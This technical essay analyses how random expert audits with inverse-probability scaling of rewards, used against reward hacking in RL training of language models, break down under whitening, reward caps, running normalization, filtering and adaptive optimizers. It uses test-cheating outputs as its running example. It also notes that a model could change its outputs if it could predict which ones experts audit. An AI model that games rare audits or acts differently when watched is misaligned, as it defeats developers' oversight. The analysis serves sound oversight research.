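# How practical reinforcement learning procedures break unbiased-in-expectation reward arguments

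## Random expert checks and the argument that they give the right reward on average

Developers use reinforcement learning to further train language models that have already learned to predict text. The model produces an answer, a program or a longer series of actions, a scorer assigns a number to the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic tests and AI judges can score every output cheaply, but a model can learn to satisfy them without doing the task. Human experts and slow, thorough automatic checks are harder to fool, but they are too expensive to use on every output.

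In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) regards one case as more central to research on overseeing AI systems, in which people could judge any particular action given enough time, but the system takes far too many actions for them to spend that time on each one. For instance, to review a single code change by an AI agent, a person may need to understand parts of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change.

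Experts can check a small random share of the outputs, with each check counting for more. If they check one output in a hundred, the trainer multiplies any correction they make by a hundred. A few lines of algebra prove that, on average over the random draw, the model receives the same reward as under a full audit, in which experts check every output. But ordinary training code rescales rewards, caps them, limits how far each update can go, and hands the result to an optimizer that keeps a running record of earlier updates. The algebra doesn't show whether the average stays correct after these steps.

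### Policy, reward and policy gradient

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt x, it produces the output y with probability π(y | x), which depends on the model's parameters. The reward is a single number assigned to the output. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the expected reward, which is the reward averaged over prompts and over the outputs the policy produces for them.

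To find such parameters, trainers follow the policy gradient. For one sampled output it is

g = r · ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters towards producing y more often and a negative one moves them away, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Usually only one score exists for the whole answer, so the same number multiplies every token's term, a point that Jang (2026) sets out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*.

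A single sample of g is noisy, but its average is exactly the gradient of the expected reward. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over outputs of π(y | x) r(y), and its gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, this gradient equals the sum of π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x), which is the average of g over sampled outputs.

Trainers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better than usual the output was. If two answers score 10 and 11, the raw formula pushes the probability of both up, while subtracting a baseline of 10.5 pushes the first down and the second up. The baseline does not change the average gradient as long as it does not depend on the output being scored. This is because probabilities sum to one, so ∇ log π averages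 to zero, and so does any fixed multiple of it. An advantage computed only by subtracting an average is called a centred advantage. Some algorithms also divide by a standard deviation, which makes an important difference.

### The scheme

Suppose that every output gets a cheap reward c from an inexpensive test or judge, and that an expert who looked at it would assign it the value v. The trainer audits each output with a known probability p. Let I equal 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it does not. The recorded reward, which is the number that enters the training loop, is

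r = c + (I / p) · (v − c)

An unaudited output keeps its proxy reward, c, while an audited output gets c plus the expert's correction, v − c, scaled up by 1/p. Here v is the expert's score and p is the probability of an audit. If there is no proxy reward, c is zero, so the rule records v/p for audited outputs and zero for the rest.

Suppose a task has two kinds of output. A bad output, such as a program that passes the tests by a trick, has a cheap reward of +1 and an expert value of −1. A good output gets 0 from both, so the cheap reward is higher for the bad output and the expert value is higher for the good one. With an audit probability of p = 0.01, the trainer records a bad output as 1 if it is unaudited and as 1 + (−2)/0.01 = −199 if it is audited. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−199) = −1, which is the expert's value. A good output receives 0 whether or not an expert sees it. Without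 the scaling, an audit would only replace +1 with −1, and the bad output's average would be 0.98, close to the 1 it would receive with no audits.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this rule on Countdown-Code, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target value and can cheat by rewriting the target in its own solution file. An answer that passes the weak test earns 1.2. In one version, the researchers wanted a cheating answer to earn −0.8 on average and audited 28% of the passing answers, so a caught cheat received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. At an audit probability of 1%, the same formula would give −198.8.

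A related scheme from the economics of tax evasion also pairs rare checks with large penalties, but it keeps the expected fine constant rather than the expected reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues replace an audited output's original reward with a better one and subtract a fine F if the original was too high by more than a set tolerance. They hold p × F constant, where p is the audit probability, so the fine at 2% auditing is ten times the fine at 20%. They don't scale the reward replacement by 1/p, so the expected reward shifts with p instead of staying at the full-audit value.

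### The proof and its premises

Fix an output, and with it c and v. The only random quantity left in the recorded reward is I, whose average is p. So

E[r | x, y] = c + (p / p) · (v − c) = v

The value of c cancels, however wrong it is. Once the output is fixed, ∇ log π(y | x) does not depend on the audit draw, so the average of r ∇ log π(y | x) over that draw is v ∇ log π(y | x), which is what a full audit would have contributed. Averaging over outputs and prompts gives the full-audit policy gradient.

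The result also holds for centred advantages. With K outputs for one prompt, the advantage of output i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, which averages to v for output i minus the group's mean v. (Including the output's own reward in the mean shrinks the average gradient by the factor (K − 1)/K, but this also happens under a full audit.) Li and colleagues prove a version of the result for centred advantages as a lemma and add that audits of different outputs need not be independent. A trainer can therefore audit whole groups together, and at a fixed policy, whether it does so affects only the noise of the raw gradient.

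Suppose a policy with a single parameter produces the bad output half the time, with ∇ log π equal to +0.5 for the bad output and −0.5 for the good one. Auditing every sample gives an average gradient of 0.5 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.25, which pushes the policy away from the bad output. Without audits, the average gradient is +0.25, which pushes the policy toward it. Under random audits, on average 99 of every 100 bad samples go unaudited and contribute +0.5 each, while the audited one contributes −99.5. The average over bad samples is therefore −0.5, and since half of all samples are bad, the average gradient is again −0.25.

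Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the weight to the gradient instead of the reward. They estimate the gradient of the probability that the model produces an accepted error, which is a wrong output that an automatic verifier accepts. The estimate is an average over all generated outputs, including those that nobody audited. Each audited error contributes ∇ log π divided by its audit probability, and every other output contributes zero. The same cancellation makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over the random choices equals the true gradient.

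The proof assumes that the trainer knows p and that p is above zero wherever the expert might disagree with the cheap reward. A trainer may audit high-stakes outputs more often, provided that the divisor for each output is the audit probability that applied to it. An output with no chance of an audit always keeps its cheap reward, and reweighting the other audits cannot correct this. Moya and colleagues never audit outputs that the verifier rejects, which is safe in their setting only because they assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the trainer divides by p but the real rate is p′, the average becomes c + (p′/p)(v − c) instead of v. With a real rate of 0.5% and a divisor of 0.01, the bad output in the example averages 1 − 1 = 0, and training no longer favors the good one.

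Given the output, whether it is audited must be independent of the expert's verdict. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which applies the same kind of correction to estimates of average outcomes, meets this condition by basing audit requests only on the case and its cheap score. Violations can look harmless. Suppose experts give up on half of their checks of bad outputs because the flaw is hard to pin down, and the trainer records those outputs as unaudited. The effective audit rate for bad outputs is then 0.5%, and their average reward is 0 again. The premise would also fail if the model could predict which outputs experts would see, because it could write those outputs differently, and the chance of an audit given the output would no longer be p.

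The proxy reward for an output must not depend on the expert's audit of that output. This condition can fail if the trainer keeps improving the proxy judge with expert verdicts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the data into folds and predicting each case with a model fitted on the other folds. If audits are drawn at known probabilities, the resulting estimate is exactly unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong.

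The expert can still be wrong. Because v is the expert's verdict, any systematic error in the verdicts carries into the average, just as it would under a full audit.

The remaining premise is that the training update is linear in the reward, meaning that doubling a reward doubles its contribution to the update and that the contributions add. This holds by construction in evaluation, when the goal is to estimate an agent's success rate, because the weighted average is the end product. But training uses the weighted reward in further computation, much of which is not linear.

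### Origins in survey statistics

Inverse-probability scaling is much older than reinforcement learning for language models. The Survey Statistician (2023) dates modern sampling theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman and lists Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952) among the later landmarks. Horvitz and Thompson estimated a total, such as the income of a whole population, from a sample whose members had unequal chances of selection. They divided each sampled value by its chance of selection and added up the results, so a household with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection stands for a hundred households. In a simple random sample of n units out of N, every unit's chance is n/N, and the method reduces to multiplying the sample mean by N, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows.

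Researchers added a predicted reward to estimates for contextual bandits, learning problems in which the learner sees the reward only for the action it took. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues give the "doubly robust" form in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*. The estimate is the predicted reward plus, when the actual reward is observed, the difference between the observed and predicted rewards divided by the probability of observing the reward. This is the audit rule with the prediction in place of c. The estimate stays unbiased for any prediction fixed in advance, and a good prediction lowers its variance.

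In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a setting for expensive human evaluation. The agent must do well in every episode but sees its reward in only some of them. In one variant, each episode has a fixed random chance of being labelled. A trainer could use an ordinary algorithm and ignore the unlabelled episodes, which for the raw gradient at constant p is the same as setting c to zero, apart from a constant factor in the step size. Christiano wanted to learn faster than that by also using the unlabelled episodes. In another variant, the agent asks for labels. Krueger, Evans and colleagues study a form of this in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop), where the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. An agent that chooses what to observe needs a way to value information, whereas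 with random labels the trainer sets the probability and can divide by it.

Survey statisticians also know the price of the method. When some units have a tiny chance of selection, the variance of the estimate becomes large, and *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* sets out to reduce it for that reason. For the recorded reward of a given output the variance is

Var(r | x, y) = (v − c)² · (1 − p) / p

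For the bad output, the variance is 4 × 99 = 396, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 around an average of −1. The variance would be only 99 without the proxy reward. It is higher here because the proxy reward has the wrong sign, which leaves the expert a larger error to correct. The average gradient is right in either case, but the gradient from one batch may be far off, and Moya and colleagues note that a single correction can fail to oppose the errors it targets.

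### From the recorded reward to the next policy

A typical training loop runs in the following order, though implementations differ in which steps they include.

1. The trainer samples a batch of outputs from the current policy and records a reward for each, after any audit correction. Many set-ups also charge a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference policy, either here or in the loss.
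2. The code may normalize the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and may cap extreme values.
3. It subtracts a baseline to form advantages. The baseline can be an average over outputs for the same prompt or the prediction of a critic, a second network trained to predict expected reward.
4. It combines the advantages with the tokens' probabilities into a loss, averaged over tokens and outputs.
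5. Within that loss, algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and clip the ratio to a narrow range around 1.
6. If the gradient of the whole batch is longer than a set limit, the code shrinks it to that limit.
7. An optimizer, usually Adam, turns the gradient into a parameter step and scales it by a running record of past gradients.
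8. The changed policy produces the next batch, and so determines which outputs the experts can see.

The proof covers only the raw gradient, which is the recorded rewards minus an average, multiplied by ∇ log π at the current policy. It does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, capping rewards, or clipping the ratio. Li and colleagues say their own lemma fails once the algorithm divides by a group's standard deviation. They add that even where the lemma holds, gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers prevent it from extending to the parameter update.

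## Which training steps preserve an average and which distort it

### The linearity test

Suppose that a training step combines the recorded rewards of n outputs into an update

u = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where rᵢ is the recorded reward of output i and wᵢ is its coefficient. The coefficients may depend on the outputs, their lengths and the current policy, but not on which outputs the experts happened to audit. Averaging over the audit draw then replaces each rᵢ with the expert's value vᵢ, so the average update equals the one a full audit would produce. If a coefficient depends on the draw, or if the step bends or cuts the rewards, the two generally differ.

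Random audits should be compared with a full audit whose rewards pass through the same code. A trainer may have good reasons to cap or normalize rewards even when experts check everything, so random audits only have to match the full audit's capped or normalized result on average.

In Li and colleagues' lemma for centred advantages, the audit scheme affects the average only through each output's audit probability multiplied by its correction. A correction of −2 on every cheating answer therefore has the same average effect as −20 on one in ten or −200 on one in a hundred.

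Subtracting a leave-one-out mean, which is the mean reward of the other outputs in the group, preserves the average because its coefficients are fixed. For a group of K outputs, subtracting the whole group's mean also preserves it, apart from the constant factor (K − 1)/K. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) proves that the leave-one-out gradient is unbiased, but the proof excludes several common steps, including capping weights, dividing by a random standard deviation and removing samples according to their outcome.

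### Caps, ratios and selection

If a step applies a function f to each recorded reward, the average result for one output is

E[f(r)] = (1 − p) · f(c) + p · f(c + (v − c)/p)

If a training step applies a function f to an unbiased estimate of a reward v, the average result equals f(v) when f is a straight line. When f is strictly convex or strictly concave, Jensen's inequality puts the average above or below f(v), respectively. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) applies this to any unbiased estimate that has some noise. A cap leaves rewards below its limit unchanged, so it preserves the average as long as no reward exceeds the limit.

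The bad output in the earlier example has a cheap reward of +1, an expert value of −1 and an audit probability of 0.01. Under a full audit its reward would be −1, which a cap at ±10 would not change. Under random audits, the cap changes the audited reward from −199 to −10, so the average becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89 instead of −1. If f is bounded, the last term of the formula approaches zero as p does, however large the correction, so the average approaches f(c), the result with no audits.

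Another distortion comes from dividing by a quantity that depends on the same audits. For a numerator N and a denominator D,

E[N/D] = (E[N] − Cov(N/D, D)) / E[D]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Suppose the trainer divides the sum of the experts' corrections by the number of audits that actually took place, instead of by the expected number. In a batch of 64 outputs at p = 0.01, about 53% of batches contain no audit, and the code has to set their correction to zero. In the other 47% the correction has the right size on average, so overall it is 47% of what it should be.

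In the one-parameter example, where half the outputs are bad, the uncorrected rewards contribute +0.25 to the gradient and a full correction contributes −0.5. The shrunken correction contributes −0.237, which leaves +0.013, so training drifts towards the bad output. With 640 outputs per batch, only 0.2% of batches lack an audit, and the error almost disappears. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar convergence for estimates that divide by a sum of random weights. It also notes that neither unbiasedness nor convergence guarantees the other.

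Selection distorts an average when the trainer keeps or discards samples according to what the audits found:

E[r | kept] = E[r] + Cov(r, S) / P(kept)

Here S is 1 for a kept sample and 0 for a discarded one. A filter that removes rewards below −100 as outliers keeps the bad output only when no expert has looked at it, so the bad output's average reward among the kept samples is +1. Discarding the outputs that experts reject, instead of penalizing them, has the same effect.

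Dropping groups whose rewards are all equal can distort the average advantage. The training system *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling prompts, dropping those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that centred advantages are unbiased over all groups but biased over the mixed groups that remain. On hard prompts, a correct answer gets too little credit. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that, with groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, the filter multiplies the average advantage of a correct answer by about 1.00 and that of an incorrect answer by 1.92. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen rather than to repeat the rare right ones.

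This does not follow for the gradient as a whole. The filter also raises the share of correct answers among those it keeps, from 10% to 17.6%, and the two effects cancel. The dropped groups had zero advantages and so added nothing to the gradient. The average gradient from a prompt's mixed groups is therefore its ordinary average gradient divided by the chance of a mixed group. That chance is 0.57 here, so the total push on correct and on incorrect answers grows by the same factor of 1.76. Gan and colleagues raised average accuracy by about five points over the best alternative when they doubled the advantages of correct answers on hard prompts, which is evidence that the doubling helps but does not show that the filter had skewed the gradient.

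The filter's effect across prompts depends on how the trainer refills the batch. If the trainer draws new prompts, each prompt survives in proportion to its chance of producing a mixed group, so hard prompts appear less often and the overall update changes only in length. If the trainer retries each prompt until it produces a mixed group, hard prompts gain weight.

### Rescaling, reweighting and reversal

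Suppose that a full audit would push the policy towards or away from behaviour j with strength gⱼ, and that random audits push it with average strength kⱼgⱼ. If every kⱼ is the same positive number, the average update changes in length but not direction. Adjusting the learning rate can correct this, unless the loss contains another term, such as a KL penalty, that is not scaled by the same factor. If the factors are positive but unequal, training makes different trade-offs between behaviours than it would under full audits. If a factor is negative, training strengthens something that the experts want to discourage, as with the bad output under capped rewards, where the factor is −0.89.

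| Step | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|
| Multiplying all rewards by a fixed positive constant | Rescales it |
| Subtracting a leave-one-out mean | None |
| Subtracting the mean of a whole group of K | Rescales it by (K − 1)/K |
| Capping rewards | None below the cap; otherwise reweights or reverses it |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Reweights it and can reverse it |
| Dropping equal-reward groups and drawing new prompts | Rescales it |
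| Dropping equal-reward groups and retrying the same prompts | Reweights prompts |

Dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts even when every reward is accurate. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, training then increases 2 arcsin √s instead of the success rate s, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The slope of that function is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%, so the same small gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt. A full audit therefore does not prevent the reweighting. Random audits add another error, because a scaled correction inflates the standard deviation of the groups in which it occurs.

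Li and colleagues work this out for a group of four cheating answers and four failed ones, where each cheating answer has a 28% chance of being audited. They add up the advantages of the cheating answers and divide by the group size, which gives −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audits. With random audits and scaled corrections, the result averages +0.016, so training slightly favors cheating instead of discouraging it. If the advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, random audits average −0.25, the same as a full audit.

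Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models on a task with the same lopsided rewards. The model forecasts the probability of a random yes-or-no event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An overconfident forecast usually earns slightly more than a cautious one but occasionally loses a lot, much as a trick does when audits are rare. The rewards in a group spread furthest apart when the unlikely event occurs, so dividing by that spread shrinks the large losses most.

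On simulated events, models trained with the division ended up giving the most extreme forecasts available, 1% or 99%. Their average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for models trained without it. For a 4-billion-parameter language model that forecast the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

### What one batch contains

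If experts audit each output with probability p = 0.01, a batch of 64 has no audits with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, exactly one with probability 0.34, and two or more with probability 0.13. If 32 of the outputs are bad, experts see none of the bad ones with probability 0.99³², or about 0.72.

In the one-parameter example, the average gradient of such a batch is +0.25 if experts see no bad output, −1.31 if they see one and −2.88 if they see two. The average over many batches is the correct −0.25, but no single batch has a gradient near that value. Nearly three-quarters of batches push towards the bad output, and the rest push away from it much harder.

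Suppose the trainer keeps only the direction of each batch's gradient and always takes a step of length 1, a crude version of what gradient norm clipping and adaptive optimizers do. About 72% of steps go towards the bad output and 28% go away from it, so the average step is 0.45 towards the bad output. Averaging over a million batches measures this bias more precisely but does not remove it. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* has a short proof that such a bias can remain after any amount of averaging. The proof uses squared error, which is zero for a perfect estimate and positive for a noisy one, so its average over noisy estimates stays above zero however many there are.

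Averaging rewards before the nonlinear step reduces the distortion. With 6,400 outputs, half of them bad, experts see about 32 bad ones, and fewer than one batch in a thousand pushes training in the wrong direction. But a larger batch only reduces distortion from steps that act on the whole batch. It doesn't reduce the distortion from capping individual rewards, or from dividing by a group's standard deviation unless the groups also grow.

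Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, calculates how group size affects the update in a case with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.9. The other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it is slightly worse on average, and the true gradient towards it is −0.025. After division by the standard deviation, the average update has the wrong sign with groups of eight (+0.112) and 16 (+0.006), and the right sign with groups of 32 (−0.060).

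Larger groups help here because they contain more independent draws. When every use of the risky action in a group shares one random payoff, the average update stays positive and reaches +0.298 with groups of 64. Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the correct sign whether payoffs are independent or shared. Auditing either all of a group or none of it also gives only one audit draw per group, whatever the group's size.

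### Unbiased steps and the final policy

Even if every gradient is unbiased, the final policy can differ on average from the one a full audit would produce. The proof averages over audits for a fixed policy, but each update changes the policy used to compute the next gradient.

The one-parameter example shows this after one step. The parameter θ starts at 0, the probability of the bad output is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training takes one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1. A full audit moves θ to −0.25 and lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.438. With random audits on the batch of 64, θ also averages −0.25, but it is +0.25 in most runs and −1.31 or lower in the others. The probability then averages 0.459, because the curve from θ to the probability flattens out and large decreases in θ lower the probability less than proportionally.

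The next gradient also differs, averaging −0.246 after a full audit and −0.219 after random audits, so by the second step even the average of θ differs, at −0.50 against −0.47. Over many steps such gaps can grow, and a run without early audits may settle on the bad behaviour.

Two experiments suggest that the noise affects real training. In one, Wang and colleagues held the expected fine constant and varied the probability of an audit. The model's win rate against its starting version, as scored by AI judges, rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in that probability. They attribute part of this rise to the variance of the training signal. But the expected reward also changed with the audit probability, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise.

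In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues trained with two schemes whose raw gradient on a given batch equals, on average, that of a full audit. Both schemes reduced cheating to about 2% or less, but their final accuracy on unseen problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than that of a deliberately biased scheme with less noise. A full audit stayed within about two points of the biased scheme, so matching the full audit's gradient on average does not explain the lower accuracy. But the training code also clipped gradients and used an adaptive optimizer, and the experiment cannot separate the distortion these steps introduce from the effect of noisy updates.

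## Reward whitening, running normalization and reward clipping

Training code often rescales the recorded rewards before computing a gradient. It may compare each reward with the rest of the batch, divide it by a measure of spread tracked over the whole run, or clip it to a fixed range. All three keep unusually large rewards from destabilizing training, but under random audits those large rewards are the experts' corrections.

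### Whitening a batch

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch of n rewards and divides by their standard deviation. This limits how much any one reward can count. Let d be the distance of an extreme reward from the batch mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to −d/(n − 1), and it is then d²/(n − 1). The variance, computed with the usual divisor n − 1, is therefore at least

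(d² + d²/(n − 1)) / (n − 1) = n · d² / (n − 1)²

Dividing the size of d by the square root of this quantity gives at most (n − 1)/√n.

With 64 outputs the limit is 63/8 = 7.875, or √(n − 1) = 7.94 if the code computes the variance with divisor n. An audited reward of −199 becomes about −7.87, and a reward of −2,000,000 would become −7.875. As the extreme reward becomes more negative, the other 63 whitened rewards all approach +1/√n, or +0.125, so the differences among them almost vanish. Li and colleagues prove both limits for the outputs of a single prompt, and the same algebra applies to a batch.

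Inverse-probability scaling cannot work under such a limit. At an audit probability of 1%, one audited bad output has to outweigh 99 unaudited ones. Each unaudited bad output gets a whitened reward of about +1 in a batch without audits, but the whitened reward of the audited one cannot fall below −7.875.

Take a batch with 32 bad and 32 good outputs. Under a full audit the bad outputs get −1 and the good ones 0, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is √(16/63) = 0.504. Each bad output then has an advantage of −0.5/0.504 = −0.99. Under random audits the result depends on how many bad outputs the experts happen to check:

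| Bad outputs audited | Chance | Standard deviation | Audited bad output | Unaudited bad output | Good output | Average over bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.504 | none | +0.992 | −0.992 | +0.992 |
| 1 | 0.234 | 24.9 | −7.87 | +0.145 | +0.105 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 35.0 | −5.52 | +0.193 | +0.164 | −0.164 |

Batches with three or more audited bad outputs have a chance of 0.4% and contribute about −0.001 to the average. The average advantage of a bad output is therefore

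0.725 × 0.992 − 0.234 × 0.105 − 0.037 × 0.164 − 0.001 = +0.69

Whitening has turned a strong push away from the bad output into a fairly strong push towards it. If the code subtracts the batch mean without dividing, the same draws average −0.5, as they would under a full audit. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this reversal because the standard deviation is about 50 times larger in a batch with one audited bad output than in a batch with none, so the batches that contain the correction get about 50 times less weight.

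### Larger batches and REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for computing the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of over each prompt's group of outputs. In a small group, each reward noticeably changes its own divisor, which biases the advantage. In a batch of 1,024 or more, the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant, and the bias shrinks as the batch grows. One version of the algorithm samples a single output per prompt and whitens across the batch. Another subtracts the mean of each prompt's group, then divides by the batch-wide standard deviation.

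The argument holds for a large enough batch, but the batch must be much larger when corrections are rare. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes normally distributed rewards, which have few extreme values. With random audits, the standard deviation stabilizes only once each batch contains many audited bad outputs, and a batch of 1,024 outputs, half of them bad, contains only about five audited bad ones. In the running example, the average advantage of a bad output is +0.69 with a batch of 64, +0.05 with 512 and −0.025 with 1,024. It becomes negative, as it should be, somewhere between 512 and 1,024.

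Even an infinitely large batch does not reproduce the full audit's advantage of −1. The recorded rewards have a mean of −0.5 and an average square of 0.5 × (0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 199²) = 198.5, so their standard deviation is √198.25, or about 14.1, compared with 0.5 under a full audit. The advantage tends to −0.5/14.1 ≈ −0.036, which has the right sign but is 28 times too small. A larger learning rate can compensate in the single-output version of REINFORCE++, where the KL penalty is part of the reward and whitening shrinks it along with the rest. In the version with group means, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so it would become 28 times stronger relative to the expert's verdict.

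Hu and colleagues report better results with batch-wide than with group-wide statistics on several tasks. On math problems solved with Python tools, the version of their method with group means averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO, which normalizes within groups. On logic puzzles the scores were 62.1 and 55.7, and on a general chat benchmark the methods tied. The tool-use comparison also changed the form of the KL penalty, so normalization may not explain the whole gap. In all of these tasks, a learned model or an automatic rule rewarded every output, so the researchers did not test rare, scaled-up corrections.

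### Fixed caps and the Atari games

Capping the recorded reward at ±10 changes the bad output's average from −1 to +0.89, as calculated earlier. With a cap of ±C, the average is 0.99 − 0.01 × C, so training favours the good output only if C is above 99, and the average is correct only if C is at least 199. A cap of ±1 gives an average of 0.98, the same as if the trainer had never divided by p. The trainer can safely cap the cheap reward and the expert's score before dividing by p, because a full audit would use the same capped values.

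Capping rewards at ±1 became standard in reinforcement learning through work on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action from the pixels on the screen. To use one learning rate for seven games with very different scoring, the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart.

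Later work used the same approach on 57 games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that the highest possible scores in these games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but with clipping the agent gets a reward of 1 for either. In Bowling, it gets the same reward for a strike as for knocking down a single pin.

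When most rewards lie outside the cap, the agent learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting a large total. This is especially harmful when only the size of a rare penalty discourages a trick, because clipping reduces that penalty to the cap.

### Pop-Art and running estimates of spread

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced the cap with a running estimate of the mean and spread. After each new training target Y, their method updates

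μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. The rate β sets the memory of the estimate, which covers roughly the last 1/β targets. Changing μ and σ would also change all of the network's predictions in the original units, so the method adjusts the last layer to cancel the change. The name Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

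The researchers measured the typical length of the gradient in each of the 57 games. With raw rewards, the range covering 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, which explains why no single learning rate worked. The range spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipped rewards and less than two with Pop-Art, from about 1 to 20. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the agent trained on clipped rewards treated them like pellets.

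A running estimate also limits how much one reward can count. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the estimate already includes a target, the normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. This is the limit √(n − 1) for a whitened batch, with n replaced by 1/β.

In one experiment in the Pop-Art paper, a network had to predict whole numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth target was 65,535. Pop-Art worked best with β at about 0.32, which limits any normalized target to about 1.5. The limit does no harm in prediction, because multiplying by σ restores the original units. A policy update is not scaled back up this way, so an expert's correction limited to 1.5 changes the policy only slightly.

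Suppose the code normalizes the running example's rewards with β = 0.01, and no bad output has been audited for a while. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a bad and a good output differ by 2 after normalization. Then an expert catches a bad output. If the code updates its running estimates with the −199 reward before normalizing it, the standard deviation jumps to about 19.9 and the correction enters training as −9.9. The normalized difference between ordinary bad and good outputs falls from 2 to 0.05. Without further audits of bad outputs, this difference would take about 620 outputs to return to 1, but such audits occur about once every 200 outputs, so the next one usually comes sooner.

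Whether this biases the average depends on the order of operations. If the code divides by an estimate based only on earlier rewards, the divisor does not depend on the current audit draw. The average update then points in the same direction as under a full audit from the same policy, although updates shortly after a correction are scaled down. But the first correction after a quiet period enters training at (−199 − 0.5)/0.5 = −399, which may wreck the policy. Updating the estimate first prevents this jump but makes the divisor depend on the draw. Van Hasselt and colleagues updated the statistics first to avoid harmful updates, while Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, updated them last and found no need to update them first.

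Dividing rewards by a constant that the trainer fixes before training avoids the conflict, because it only rescales the average update.

An estimate based on all rewards since the start of training comes close to a frozen scale once it includes many audits. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski et al., 2021) compares such an estimate with Pop-Art on the game Asterix. The game's six-digit score counter resets to zero at a million points, which gives the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. After these resets, Pop-Art's estimate of the spread jumped and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. The all-time estimate and the learning that used it stayed steady.

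Schaul and colleagues add a safeguard because the first very large reward could otherwise cause an enormous update. They divide by the current batch's spread whenever it exceeds the all-time spread. In the running example, this would apply to every batch with an audited bad output, because even one such output raises the batch's spread to 24.9, above the long-run value of 14.1. The average advantage of a bad output would be −0.006 instead of −0.036, so the safeguard would remove about five-sixths of the correction.

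### Where Pop-Art did worse

On Video Pinball and Star Gunner, Pop-Art scored well below the capped agent. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned a worse strategy even though removing the cap made its reward more accurate. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The capped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short horizon, since both optimize reward over only the next dozen or so seconds.

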